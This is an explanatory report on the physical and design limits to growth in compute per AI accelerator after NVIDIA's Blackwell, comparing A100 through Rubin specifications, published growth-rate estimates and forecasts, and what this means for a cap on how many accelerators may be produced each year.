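# Physical limits on the growth of compute per AI accelerator after Blackwell

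## What determines the compute of one accelerator, and why a production cap depends on it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and large AI models train and run on machines that hold thousands of them. The American company NVIDIA makes the most widely used ones and still sells them as graphics processing units (GPUs) because they developed from graphics hardware. The compute of an accelerator is the number of arithmetic operations it can carry out each second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of this number at 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic.

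Whether anything like that pace can continue after Blackwell, the generation NVIDIA introduced in 2024, depends on transistors, silicon area, heat and number formats. The answer matters to data-centre planners. It also matters for any policy that caps how many accelerators the world may produce in a year, because such a cap would not limit the compute of each one.

### Dies, packages and accelerators

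A factory makes chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by building up layers that form transistors, the microscopic switches in digital circuits. A lithography machine projects the pattern of each layer through a mask, or reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time. On standard machines this rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or about 858 mm², which is called the reticle limit. The factory then saws the wafer into pieces called dies, and in practice a die can be no larger than the reticle limit. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name, such as N7 or N3 at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes NVIDIA's dies. The number in the name does not correspond to any measurement on the chip.

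To be useful, a die needs power, external connections and plenty of nearby memory, so the manufacturer mounts it next to stacks of memory chips on a common base. This assembly is called a package. An accelerator is one package, sold and counted as a unit, however many dies it holds.

NVIDIA's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) each have one compute die. Blackwell has two, each about as large as the reticle limit allows. NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet (2025) lists a bandwidth of 10 terabytes per second for the link between them, and software can treat the pair as a single GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to earlier boards, from the Kepler and Maxwell generations (2012 and 2015), that carried several GPU dies joined by a much slower connection. NVIDIA still makes a die as large as the reticle limit allows before adding another. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, explained that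 communication within a die is denser and faster and uses less energy than communication between dies.

### How an accelerator multiplies matrices

A layer of a neural network multiplies a grid of input numbers by a second grid, the weights learned in training. To get one entry of the result, the processor multiplies each number in a row of the first grid by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the products. So the basic step is a multiply-add, which engineers count as two operations.

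Multiplying two four-by-four matrices gives 16 entries, each needing four multiply-adds, or 64 in total. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per clock cycle, the interval between the regular pulses that keep the circuits in step. NVIDIA's first Tensor Core, a circuit introduced in 2017 that takes in whole small matrices, did all 64 in one cycle. Software cuts larger matrices into tiles, feeds the tiles through and adds up the partial results. Much of the gain comes from needing fewer instructions. In 64-bit arithmetic on the A100, one matrix instruction replaces eight ordinary ones, which saves instruction fetching, scheduling and register reads (NVIDIA, 2020).

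NVIDIA's A100 has 108 processing blocks (streaming multiprocessors) with four Tensor Cores each, and every Tensor Core does 256 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the chip does 108 × 4 × 256 × 2, or 221,184, operations per cycle. Its clock runs at up to 1,410 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. At that speed, the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second, which matches the figure in its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2021).

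An accelerator's compute is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion of them. (Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation.) The figure is a peak that assumes every Tensor Core is busy in every cycle and the clock holds its top speed, neither of which is guaranteed in real work. NVIDIA lists the same 312 trillion FLOP/s for a 250-watt A100 card and a 400-watt A100 module, which makes sense only if the figure is based on the top clock speed and ignores how long each version can hold it.

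Any such figure means little without two more details. The first is the precision, which is the number of bits the accelerator uses to represent each number. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit formats that divide their bits differently between range and exactness, FP8 uses eight bits, and FP4 uses four. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's version of FP4, in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor.

FLOP/s figures also differ in whether they are dense or sparse. From the A100 on, Tensor Cores can double their nominal rate by skipping zeros, provided that at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. But developers must first prune the network into that pattern, and NVIDIA described using sparsity in training without losing accuracy as an active research area. Dense FLOP/s excludes this doubling and is the safer measure. NVIDIA's headline figures are often sparse, which it discloses in a footnote.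 Its H100 datasheet, for example, lists a sparse figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Comparing that with the A100's dense 312 trillion gives a sixfold improvement, but the real one is 3.2-fold.

### Five factors

The arithmetic for the A100 went from the number of Tensor Cores to FLOP/s. For asking about physical limits it helps to start from the silicon instead:

> compute per accelerator = number of dies × area per die × transistors per area × operations per transistor per clock cycle × clock rate

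This is an identity, so by itself it predicts nothing. It is useful for tracing the source of growth, because compute per accelerator can double only if one factor on the right, or the product of several, doubles.

For the A100, the factors are one die, 826 mm², 65.6 million transistors per mm², about four operations per million transistors per cycle, and 1.41 billion cycles per second. The fourth factor is small because most of the transistors do no multiplying. They store numbers, move them around or control the other transistors. Some are unused, because the A100 uses only 108 of the die's 128 processing blocks. Better design could therefore raise the fourth factor, as Tensor Cores did.

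Narrower number formats affect the same factor. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. Binary multipliers scale the same way, so multipliers for shorter numbers need far fewer transistors, and more of them fit in the same space. Storage and wiring shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. In Blackwell, throughput doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Tirumala and Wong give 4,096 dense multiply-adds per cycle for one of its processing blocks at 16 bits, 8,192 at FP8 and 16,384 at FP4, all on the same silicon. Narrower formats represent each number less precisely, and whether a model still works well enough with them is a separate question from how fast the chip runs.

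Power holds back the last factor, and more than that one. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, and the energy ends up as heat. Roughly,

> power ≈ transistors switching per cycle × capacitance of each × voltage² × clock rate

A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and heat grows with the square of the voltage, so heat rises faster than clock speed. The cooling system can remove only a limited amount of heat, and the thermal design power (TDP) is the amount, in watts, that it must be able to remove. Within a fixed TDP, a designer can run the clock faster and leave more of the die idle, or keep more transistors busy at a slower clock. The five factors are therefore not independent. If a new node fits 50% more transistors and each still takes as much energy to switch, the accelerator cannot use them all at the old clock rate without more cooling.

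NVIDIA's two versions of Blackwell illustrate how throughput increases with power. NVIDIA rates the version for eight-GPU servers at 9 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 with a TDP of up to 1,000 watts, and the version for its 72-GPU racks at 10 petaFLOP/s with up to 1,200 watts. The second version has 11% more throughput for 20% more power. NVIDIA's figures are rounded and the second version has slightly faster memory, so the ratio is only approximate.

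### Five accelerators compared

The table gives throughput in petaFLOP/s. A dagger marks figures that do not come from NVIDIA.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| TSMC node | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | N3P† |
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Area per die (mm²) | 826 | 814 | over 800 | reticle-sized | about 800† |
| Transistors (billion) | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
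| BF16, dense | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.25–2.5 | 2.5† | 4 |
| FP8, dense | none | 1.98 | 4.5–5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| FP4, dense | none | none | 9–10 | 15 | 35 |
| Highest sparse figure | 0.62 (BF16) | 3.96 (FP8) | 18–20 (FP4) | 20 (FP4) | 50 (FP4) |
| TDP (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,000–1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300† |

The release years for the H100 and B200 are the years in which NVIDIA introduced their architectures. The B300, or Blackwell Ultra, is a revision of Blackwell. Its column describes the 1,400-watt version that NVIDIA presents in its description of the chip. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, each B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOP/s at FP4, based on the total NVIDIA lists for the server. Halving the sparse figure gives the dense figure for the A100, H100 and B200, but not for the B300 or Rubin.

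NVIDIA announced Rubin, the first generation after Blackwell, on 5 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). NVIDIA's specification page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, lists 35 petaFLOP/s of NVFP4 per GPU for training, which is dense, and 50 for inference (running a finished model), which NVIDIA marks as sparse. Each GPU has 336 billion transistors and two reticle-limited dies, according to NVIDIA's description of the architecture. The process node comes from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (2026), and the die area from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

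The power figure is the least certain entry. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites reports, unconfirmed by NVIDIA, that the rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The specification page gives no TDP, but it lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including everything else in the building. That count assumes NVIDIA's power-management software, which runs the chips at more power-efficient settings. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the server maker 2CRSi, projects about 24 kilowatts for a server with eight Rubin GPUs, or 3 kilowatts per GPU including the processors, networking and other parts. Both estimates are consistent with a TDP of around 2 kilowatts, but neither is precise enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2.3.

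In the table, dense BF16 throughput rose 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100 while the transistor count rose only 1.5-fold, so the product of the identity's last two factors, operations per transistor and clock rate, slightly more than doubled. Since then, that product has not grown at 16 bits. The B200 has 2.6 times the transistors of the H100 and 2.3 to 2.5 times the BF16 throughput. Rubin has 1.6 times the transistors of the B200 and 1.6 times the BF16 throughput of the 1,200-watt version. All of the growth in BF16 throughput after 2022 came from more silicon per package and more transistors per square millimetre.

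In the FP8 row, by contrast, throughput rises 3.5-fold from that B200 to Rubin. Between the B200 and the B300, only FP4 throughput changed. The rate of improvement therefore depends on which precision is compared. Comparing the A100 at BF16 with the B300 at FP4 gives a 48-fold gain, although like-for-like throughput rose eightfold over the same period.

### What a production cap limits

A production cap, in the sense used here, is an agreed limit on how many accelerators may be made in a year. It counts packages. Suppose the limit is *N* accelerators and the compute of each new one grows by a fraction *g* every year. After *t* years, a year's permitted production adds up to

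> *N* × (compute of one accelerator at the start) × (1 + *g*)^*t*

The cap loosens each year by the amount that total rises. The rate of loosening is *g* for any *N*, so a strict cap loosens as fast as a generous one.

Suppose an agreement caps production at one million accelerators a year and compute per accelerator grows 36% a year, well below the roughly 62% implied by the doubling time of Del Sozzo and colleagues. If the first year's output is all B200s, each providing 4.5 petaFLOP/s of dense FP8, it totals 4.5 million petaFLOP/s. One million new accelerators would provide 1.36 times as much compute a year later, 1.85 times as much after two years and 2.52 times as much after three, or 11.3 million petaFLOP/s. Production would still comply with the cap, but that year's output would equal about 2.5 million B200s. To hold the compute added each year constant, the parties would have had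 to cut the limit to about 400,000 accelerators by then.

If none wear out, the accelerators produced over the four years together have as much compute as 6.7 million first-year accelerators, compared with the four million that a reader of the treaty might expect.

How much a cap loosens also depends on what it counts. Under a limit of one million packages a year, NVIDIA could have made one million large dies a year in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and two million in the Blackwell generation. That change nearly doubles the silicon allowed under the cap, without any improvement in the transistor. An equivalent limit on dies, or on square millimetres of silicon, would not have allowed two million dies.

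## The case for extrapolating the historical growth rate

The simplest forecast of *g*, the yearly growth in compute per accelerator, is its past value. People who forecast this way do not claim to know how engineers will deliver the next doubling, but they point out that earlier doublings happened even though few people could have named their source in advance.

NVIDIA argues most confidently for extrapolating the historical growth rate, while academic and non-profit researchers have done most of the work of measuring it. Estimates of past growth range from 36% to 138% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply compute by 22 and the higher rate by almost 6,000, so an extrapolated forecast depends heavily on which estimate is used.

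### Huang's law and the yearly roadmap

Huang's law, named by *IEEE Spectrum* after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes the growth in how fast a single GPU runs AI models. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on NVIDIA's blog, put this growth at 1,000-fold in ten years. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, splits the gain into factors that multiply together. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the split to Blackwell, for a total gain of 5,000-fold in 12 years.

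| Source of the gain | K20X (2012) to H100 (2022) | K20X (2012) to B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | none | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Almost all of the growth in compute per accelerator from the H100 to the B200 came from halving the number of bits per value and putting a second die in the package. Instructions and sparsity contributed nothing new. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk at the National University of Singapore (Dally, 2026), Dally said NVIDIA had "kind of cheated a little bit" by adding the second die.

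An earlier edition of this NVIDIA chart allows a small test of extrapolation. It appears in slides on an ACM website and ends with the A100, showing a 317-fold gain in eight years. Extending that pace by four years would have predicted a 5,600-fold gain by 2024, close to the roughly 5,100-fold gain calculated from NVIDIA's figure for the B200. Making this forecast would not have required foreseeing four-bit arithmetic or the second die.

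Since late 2023, NVIDIA has also planned to release new accelerators every year. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) lists Rubin at 50 petaFLOP/s, its sparse FP4 figure, and a four-die version due in 2027 at 100 petaFLOP/s. Even Rubin's dense FP4 figure is 3.5 times that of the B200, which came out two years earlier.

A roadmap like this is better evidence than a trend line for the few years it covers, because the company must already have designed much of what it lists. Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Customers also plan land, power and cooling around the roadmap's dates, so NVIDIA has strong reasons to keep to them.

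### Measurements of past growth

Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at MIT, collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve:

> throughput = α × e^(β × year)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary regression can estimate. Yearly growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For dense 16-bit arithmetic across all 102 GPUs, they found growth of 62.3% a year, which gives the doubling time of 1.43 years. They also fitted a set of 18 GPUs, the best performer of each year with a published price, and found growth of 68.7% a year and a doubling time of 1.32 years.

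Little of that growth came from drawing more power. Among the best GPUs, TDP rose 8.6% a year and throughput per watt rose 55.4%, which combine to give the 68.7%. This is among the study's more encouraging results for the trend continuing, since power draw is hard to keep increasing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets a much lower figure of 36% a year at 16 bits, or a doubling every 2.3 years, from a dataset that also covers AMD, Intel, Huawei and other makers. Its 2023 study of 47 accelerators common in machine-learning research and 1,948 other GPUs found the same doubling time at 32 bits, and the trend had been regular for nearly two decades.

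*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at the chips that companies and governments had installed. It covered 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Throughput per chip at 16 bits rose 1.6-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.7. If the paper's trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips and 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 10 petaFLOP/s per chip. Rubin has 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits.

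All of these rates describe peak throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that off-chip memory bandwidth grew more slowly, by 29.6% a year for the best GPU of each year. An accelerator that has to wait for data does not reach its peak, so useful compute may have grown less than any of these peak rates suggest.

### Why the rates differ

| | What it covers | Tensor Cores | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
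|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips from many makers | Separate series | 36% | 2.3 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Chips in leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Included | 60% | 1.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Included from 2017 | 62% | 1.43 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best of each year | 18 of those GPUs | Included from 2017 | 69% | 1.32 |
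| Huang's law | NVIDIA's leading GPUs, 2016–2024 | Included, with sparsity and narrower formats | 138% | 0.8 |

Tensor Cores probably explain much of the gap between Epoch AI and the MIT group. An H100 can do about 130 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and 990 trillion on its Tensor Cores. Epoch AI puts these in separate series and treats Tensor Cores as an improvement on top of the 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit figure for GPUs from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, and the Tensor Core figure for any GPU that has one. So their curve includes both the move from 32 bits to 16 and the move to Tensor Cores.

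They defend this by arguing that the two kinds of core compete for space on the die, so a designer can shrink one to enlarge the other. Epoch AI's data support this argument. On ordinary cores at 32 bits, the H100 does 67 trillion operations per second and the B200 only 62 trillion, despite having 2.6 times as many transistors. Anyone who followed that series alone would conclude that NVIDIA stopped making progress in 2022. Epoch AI's separation is also incomplete, because the B200 appears with 2.2 petaFLOP/s in both of its 16-bit series.

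The pooled figure therefore describes past growth better, but it is a riskier basis for a forecast because NVIDIA can move from ordinary cores to Tensor Cores only once. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic is on average about eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. That one-time gain equals about seven years of ordinary growth at a doubling every 2.3 years.

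The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI's dataset includes gaming cards and low-power cards such as NVIDIA's L4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives rarely used hardware too much weight. Pilz and colleagues similarly explain their own high figure by noting that the owners of leading supercomputers buy leading chips, which improve faster than average ones. For a production cap, the leading chips matter most, because a manufacturer with a fixed number of units to make has every reason to make the best it can.

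Much of the growth in Huang's law comes from a change in which operations are counted. Del Sozzo and colleagues derived the 138% annual rate from a chart that Huang showed in 2024, which runs from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. But the B200 figure is for four-bit operations with sparsity, which skips zeros. The shorter numbers account for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, and this still includes the effect of Tensor Cores and the second die. The chart in Dally's Hot Chips slides, *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), also mixes number formats. Its axis is labelled in 8-bit operations, but its first point is the K20X's 32-bit figure.

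Huang's law describes a combination of better hardware and less precise arithmetic. The law isn't wrong, because developers who can use four-bit numbers do get the extra speed, but precision cannot keep falling for long when numbers are already down to four bits.

### The substitution argument

The best reason to extrapolate is that past growth came from a series of different improvements, with new ones following when an earlier one ran out. In the late twentieth century, processors sped up mainly because smaller transistors could switch faster without producing more heat per unit of area, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. When it broke down in the 2000s, clock rates levelled off and chip designers turned to many cores working in parallel, which is how GPUs are built. NVIDIA then added 16-bit hardware in 2016, Tensor Cores in 2017, sparsity in 2020, FP8 in 2022, and FP4 and a second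 die in 2024.

A forecast based on known limits tends to be too pessimistic because it includes the obstacles people can see but leaves out the solutions nobody has found yet. In 2015, there was good reason to expect GPU progress to slow, since clock rates had stalled and each new process node saved less energy than the last. Yet the best data-centre GPU of 2017 had about 13 times the throughput of the best one of 2015, mostly because NVIDIA had redesigned how its GPUs did arithmetic.

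Dally's accounting is the best support for this argument. Manufacturing contributed a factor of 3 out of 5,000, so most of the gain would have occurred even if transistors had stopped improving after 2012. He measured that factor by performance per watt. Manufacturing's contribution could be larger by other measures, but hardly enough to reverse the conclusion. The incentive to find new sources of growth is also stronger now, and demand for AI compute funds the search on a scale that nobody could have financed in 2012.

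Rubin looks like another instance. Business Chief's *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight* reports that at the chip's launch in January 2026, Huang credited a new number format for the size of its performance gain, given that it had only 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor. NVIDIA also describes designing processors, networking, storage and software together as essential, and says that the Rubin platform cuts the cost of running AI models to a tenth. Such system-level gains could raise the useful output of a capped number of accelerators even if the accelerators themselves stopped improving.

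The history of CPUs is less encouraging. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that 68.7% a year is only slightly below the growth of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. Extrapolating Intel's trend would have been badly wrong. The substitute that appeared was a different product, the GPU. Substitution may therefore sustain growth in computing as a whole but not in any one kind of device, which is what a production cap concerns.

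### What another decade would require

If dense 16-bit throughput keeps growing for ten more years, it would rise 22-fold at Epoch AI's rate of 36% a year, or 127-fold at the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for all GPUs. Manufacturing would supply a factor of about 2.5 if it keeps contributing at the pace Dally gives. Other sources would have to supply a further factor of 9 in the slower case and 51 in the faster one.

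Two past sources of growth, narrower formats and sparsity, do not count towards dense 16-bit throughput. A third, better instructions, is nearly exhausted. Dally says that fetching and decoding an instruction once took 20 times as much energy as the multiply-add it triggered, and that this overhead is now about 11%. Removing the rest would save very little. If extra dies had to supply the whole factor of 9, a package would need about 17 dies, compared with Rubin's two. The alternative is to get more arithmetic out of each transistor, as Tensor Cores did, or to find a new source of growth.

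Dally expects progress to continue. In his 2024 slides, he estimates that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would improve efficiency another tenfold, but he gives no date. He puts the gain over the previous 12 years at 1,250-fold. An advocate of extrapolation can fairly argue that any such list is incomplete, since it covers only ideas people already have. But the forecast then depends on unforeseen improvements continuing to arrive, and there is only a short record of them doing so.

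The quality of the fit hides how short it is. For the best GPU of each year, the line of Del Sozzo and colleagues has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation. But throughput rose 6,400-fold over the period, and with a range that wide R² stays close to 1 even if a typical chip lies 40% or 50% off the line. It helps to divide the period:

- From 2007 to 2015, the best GPU's throughput grew 51% a year.
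- From 2015 to 2017, it grew 13-fold in total.
- From 2017 to 2025, it grew 44% a year. Without Blackwell's second die, this would have been about 32%.

Growth was below 68.7% in both of the long stretches. The jump between them raises the fitted rate, and regression exaggerates the effect, because a step in the middle of a series raises the fitted slope 1.5 times as much as it raises average growth from start to finish. Extrapolating 68.7% growth assumes another equally large jump within the next 18 years, or several smaller ones.

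The trend estimated by Pilz and colleagues has a similar problem. The 57 machines in their data used mostly three NVIDIA chips, the V100, A100 and H100, so the trend rests largely on two steps from one chip to the next, of 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold. The confidence interval is narrow because of the number of machines, and it does not reflect the uncertainty about the size of the next step.

Uneven growth can also make a trend seem to have ended when it has not. Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Then Blackwell took over the market, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. This measure depends on prices as well as chip performance, but it suggests that growth over any two-year period may be a poor guide to the trend.

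Rubin is the first test of these trends after Blackwell. Its 4 petaFLOP/s of dense BF16 is a gain of about 26% a year over the faster version of the B200. Growth of 36% a year would have given 4.6 petaFLOP/s and growth of 62% would have given 6.6, so Rubin falls short of every published trend at 16 bits. At FP8 the gain is 87% a year, well above every trend except Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their study because 16-bit growth had been a good guide to both. It no longer is, since FP8 on Rubin is more than four times as fast as BF16, and the long historical record covers only 16-bit performance, which NVIDIA has stopped favouring.

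## The case for expecting slower growth

People who expect compute per accelerator to grow more slowly than it has give two reasons. Some point out that a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, and they expect progress to stop when manufacturers can no longer shrink transistors. Others think a slowdown has already begun, because most past growth came from improvements that designers can make only once. If the first group is right, a production cap would loosen at close to the old rate until the early 2030s and then hardly at all. If the second group is right, it would loosen slowly from the start.

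### A model in which progress stops

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu worked out the hard stop in most detail, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They took 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and looked for the properties that best explain speed. Out of 21 candidates they kept two. One is the number of cores, meaning the ordinary arithmetic units, and the other is process size, the figure in nanometres that manufacturers give for a process node. The fitted equation is

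> log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

The equation describes 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores and accounts for 95% of the variation between GPUs. The H100 is a fair test because it was released after the period the data cover. It has 16,896 ordinary cores, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre-class process. The equation predicts just under 50 trillion FLOP/s and the real figure is 67 trillion, a tolerable error for a model with two inputs.

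In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. With both trends in the equation, performance doubles about every 2.4 years. About four-fifths of that growth comes from the added cores, so smaller transistors matter mainly because they let more cores fit on a die.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then added two limits, one on how small transistors can get and one on how few transistors each core can have. The physical estimates they collected for the first limit range from about 0.5 nanometres, the spacing of the repeating pattern in a silicon crystal, to 3 nanometres for the gate, the part of a conventional transistor that turns the current on and off. They treated 0.7 nanometres, roughly the thinnest transistor part anyone had built in a laboratory, as a hard boundary, and gave most weight to limits below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking,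 designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. Every GPU in the data had at least 600,000 transistors per core, and those used for large machine-learning experiments had at least about 2.4 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed a minimum centred on about 1.35 million.

The projection combines 1,000 runs, each with different draws for both limits and for the growth in cores. In each run, performance growth slows when transistors stop shrinking, at a median date of 2030, and stops when cores cannot be built with fewer transistors, at a median date of 2033. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 0.1 to 1 petaFLOP/s.

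Other forecasts give similar dates. The 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document, projected that the shrinking of chip features would level off around 2028. An essay on Moore's law in the magazine Asterisk gives one physical reason. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and once that energy is as low as the energy of random thermal motion, a transistor turns on and off by itself. The essay cites a 2015 estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, and projects that manufacturers will reach that length by 2030.

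### The ceiling compared with Blackwell and Rubin

The B200's ordinary cores reach 0.062 petaFLOP/s at 32 bits, which is below the predicted range. If Rubin's ordinary cores improved in line with its transistor count, they would reach about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, the bottom of that range. The predicted ceiling therefore remains unbroken for the precision and circuits that the model covers.

Tensor Cores have already exceeded the predicted performance range, which was expected to hold into the 2030s. For 32-bit work they use TF32, a less precise format. At half the 16-bit rate, the B200 would reach 1.1 to 1.25 petaFLOP/s in TF32 and Rubin about 2, both above the top of the range.

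This shows that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's ceiling has little bearing on AI accelerators, though it doesn't refute their claim about transistors, since they said they were leaving Tensor Cores out. NVIDIA has put its new transistors into Tensor Cores, so the modeled series has stalled for reasons unrelated to atomic limits on transistor size. If NVIDIA had divided Rubin's 336 billion transistors into ordinary cores of 1.35 million each, the fitted equation would give about 0.7 petaFLOP/s, close to the top of the range, without any further shrinking of transistors.

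### Objections to the hard stop

The most damaging objection to the model came from readers, who pointed out that process size is a made-up number and that transistors per square millimetre would be a better measure. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew process size was only a stand-in, and defended it by showing that it had closely tracked the smallest real dimension of a transistor. But TSMC can already make Rubin on a process named for 3 nanometres, below the *Asterisk* essay's floor of 4 to 5 nanometres, because no gate on the chip is that short.

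The label also exaggerates progress. It fell from 7 to 3 nanometers between the A100 and Rubin. If those were real lengths, density would have risen 5.4-fold, but it rose about 3.2-fold, or 21% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac that density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack layers of transistors cheaply. At 21% a year, that would take 15 to 24 years, so a limit defined by density would come later, between 2036 and 2045.

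Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's argument about die size also looks weaker now. They estimated that even a tenfold increase in die area would raise performance only about threefold, based on Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a processor core's speed rises with the square root of its transistor count. The rule applies to making one core more complex, whereas GPU designers add more cores. When NVIDIA added a second die in the B200, 16-bit throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of transistors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also said that larger GPUs would not improve performance per dollar, "which is, in some sense, ultimately what matters", but performance per accelerator matters more under a cap on the number of accelerators.

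The same method gives a higher ceiling for the median GPU (0.3 to 5 petaFLOP/s) than for the best GPUs, which can't be true of a physical limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu attribute this to the faster recent growth of median GPUs, and trust the lower ceiling more. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the fitted trends, not only on physics.

The model's caveats point in both directions. It assumes that shrinking will continue at the pace of the previous 15 years, but research costs are rising, so the last steps might take longer. It does not model heat separately, though heat could end progress sooner, and it leaves out 3D chip designs, which could raise the ceiling. The Asterisk essay expects new packaging and 3D designs to improve transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, which looks optimistic now that Rubin has arrived with a conventional flat layout. In discussion with readers, the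 model's creators said they expected progress to slow but not stop completely.

A size limit makes it unsafe to assume that shrinking will continue in the 2030s, but it probably can't establish more than that. It gives no reason to expect a slowdown before then.

### Gains that can happen only once

The argument from one-time gains gives a reason to expect slower growth. It starts from Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain between 2012 and 2022. Because his factors multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale. Number formats account for 40% of the gain, instructions for 37%, the manufacturing process for 13% and sparsity for 10%.

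An advocate of extrapolation takes these figures as good news, since progress hardly depended on shrinking. A sceptic notices that only the 13% came from something that happens again and again. The process contributed 2.5-fold in ten years, or 9.6% a year, and the other gains each have an end:

- **Number formats.** In Dally's 2023 slides, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, which fits his factor of 16. But Dally credits the next halving, to 4 bits, with only another factor of 2. At that rate, going all the way down to a single bit would add a factor of 4, and no format can go further.
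- **Instructions.** Removing what is left of the instruction overhead, about 11%, would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 1.1.
- **Sparsity.** Another doubling would need networks in which three of every four values are zero, and those are harder to train without losing accuracy.

Del Sozzo and colleagues likewise call it "implausible from both physical and functional perspectives" that the number of bits in number formats can keep falling, and they reject Huang's law as a basis for forecasts for that reason. Each number needs at least one bit, and a model's numbers must be precise enough for it to work. Their judgement concerns only this source of growth, and they do not predict that GPU progress in general will slow.

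If nothing replaced these gains, growth would come from process improvements and higher power draw. Dally's process factor measures performance per watt, so an accelerator that also draws more power gains more performance. If TDP keeps rising at its historical 8.6% a year, process and power together would raise performance by 19% a year, or a factor of 5.7 over a decade. Even the lowest of the historical trends would give a factor of 22 over the same period.

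This calculation probably understates the contribution of manufacturing. In the data that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used, the number of transistors per GPU doubled every 2.7 years, which is about a 13-fold increase in a decade, far more than 2.5-fold. NVIDIA could not have added so many Tensor Cores without the extra transistors, so some of the credit that Dally gives to instructions and formats belongs to manufacturing. The recurring part of past growth was therefore larger than 13%, which weakens the case for a slowdown, but future design ideas will also be worth less if the supply of transistors slows.

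Dally himself expects further gains from chip design. The future directions he lists include storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and the small-block scaling that NVIDIA has since used in NVFP4. As evidence, he describes a test chip, made on a 5-nanometre process, that performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100.

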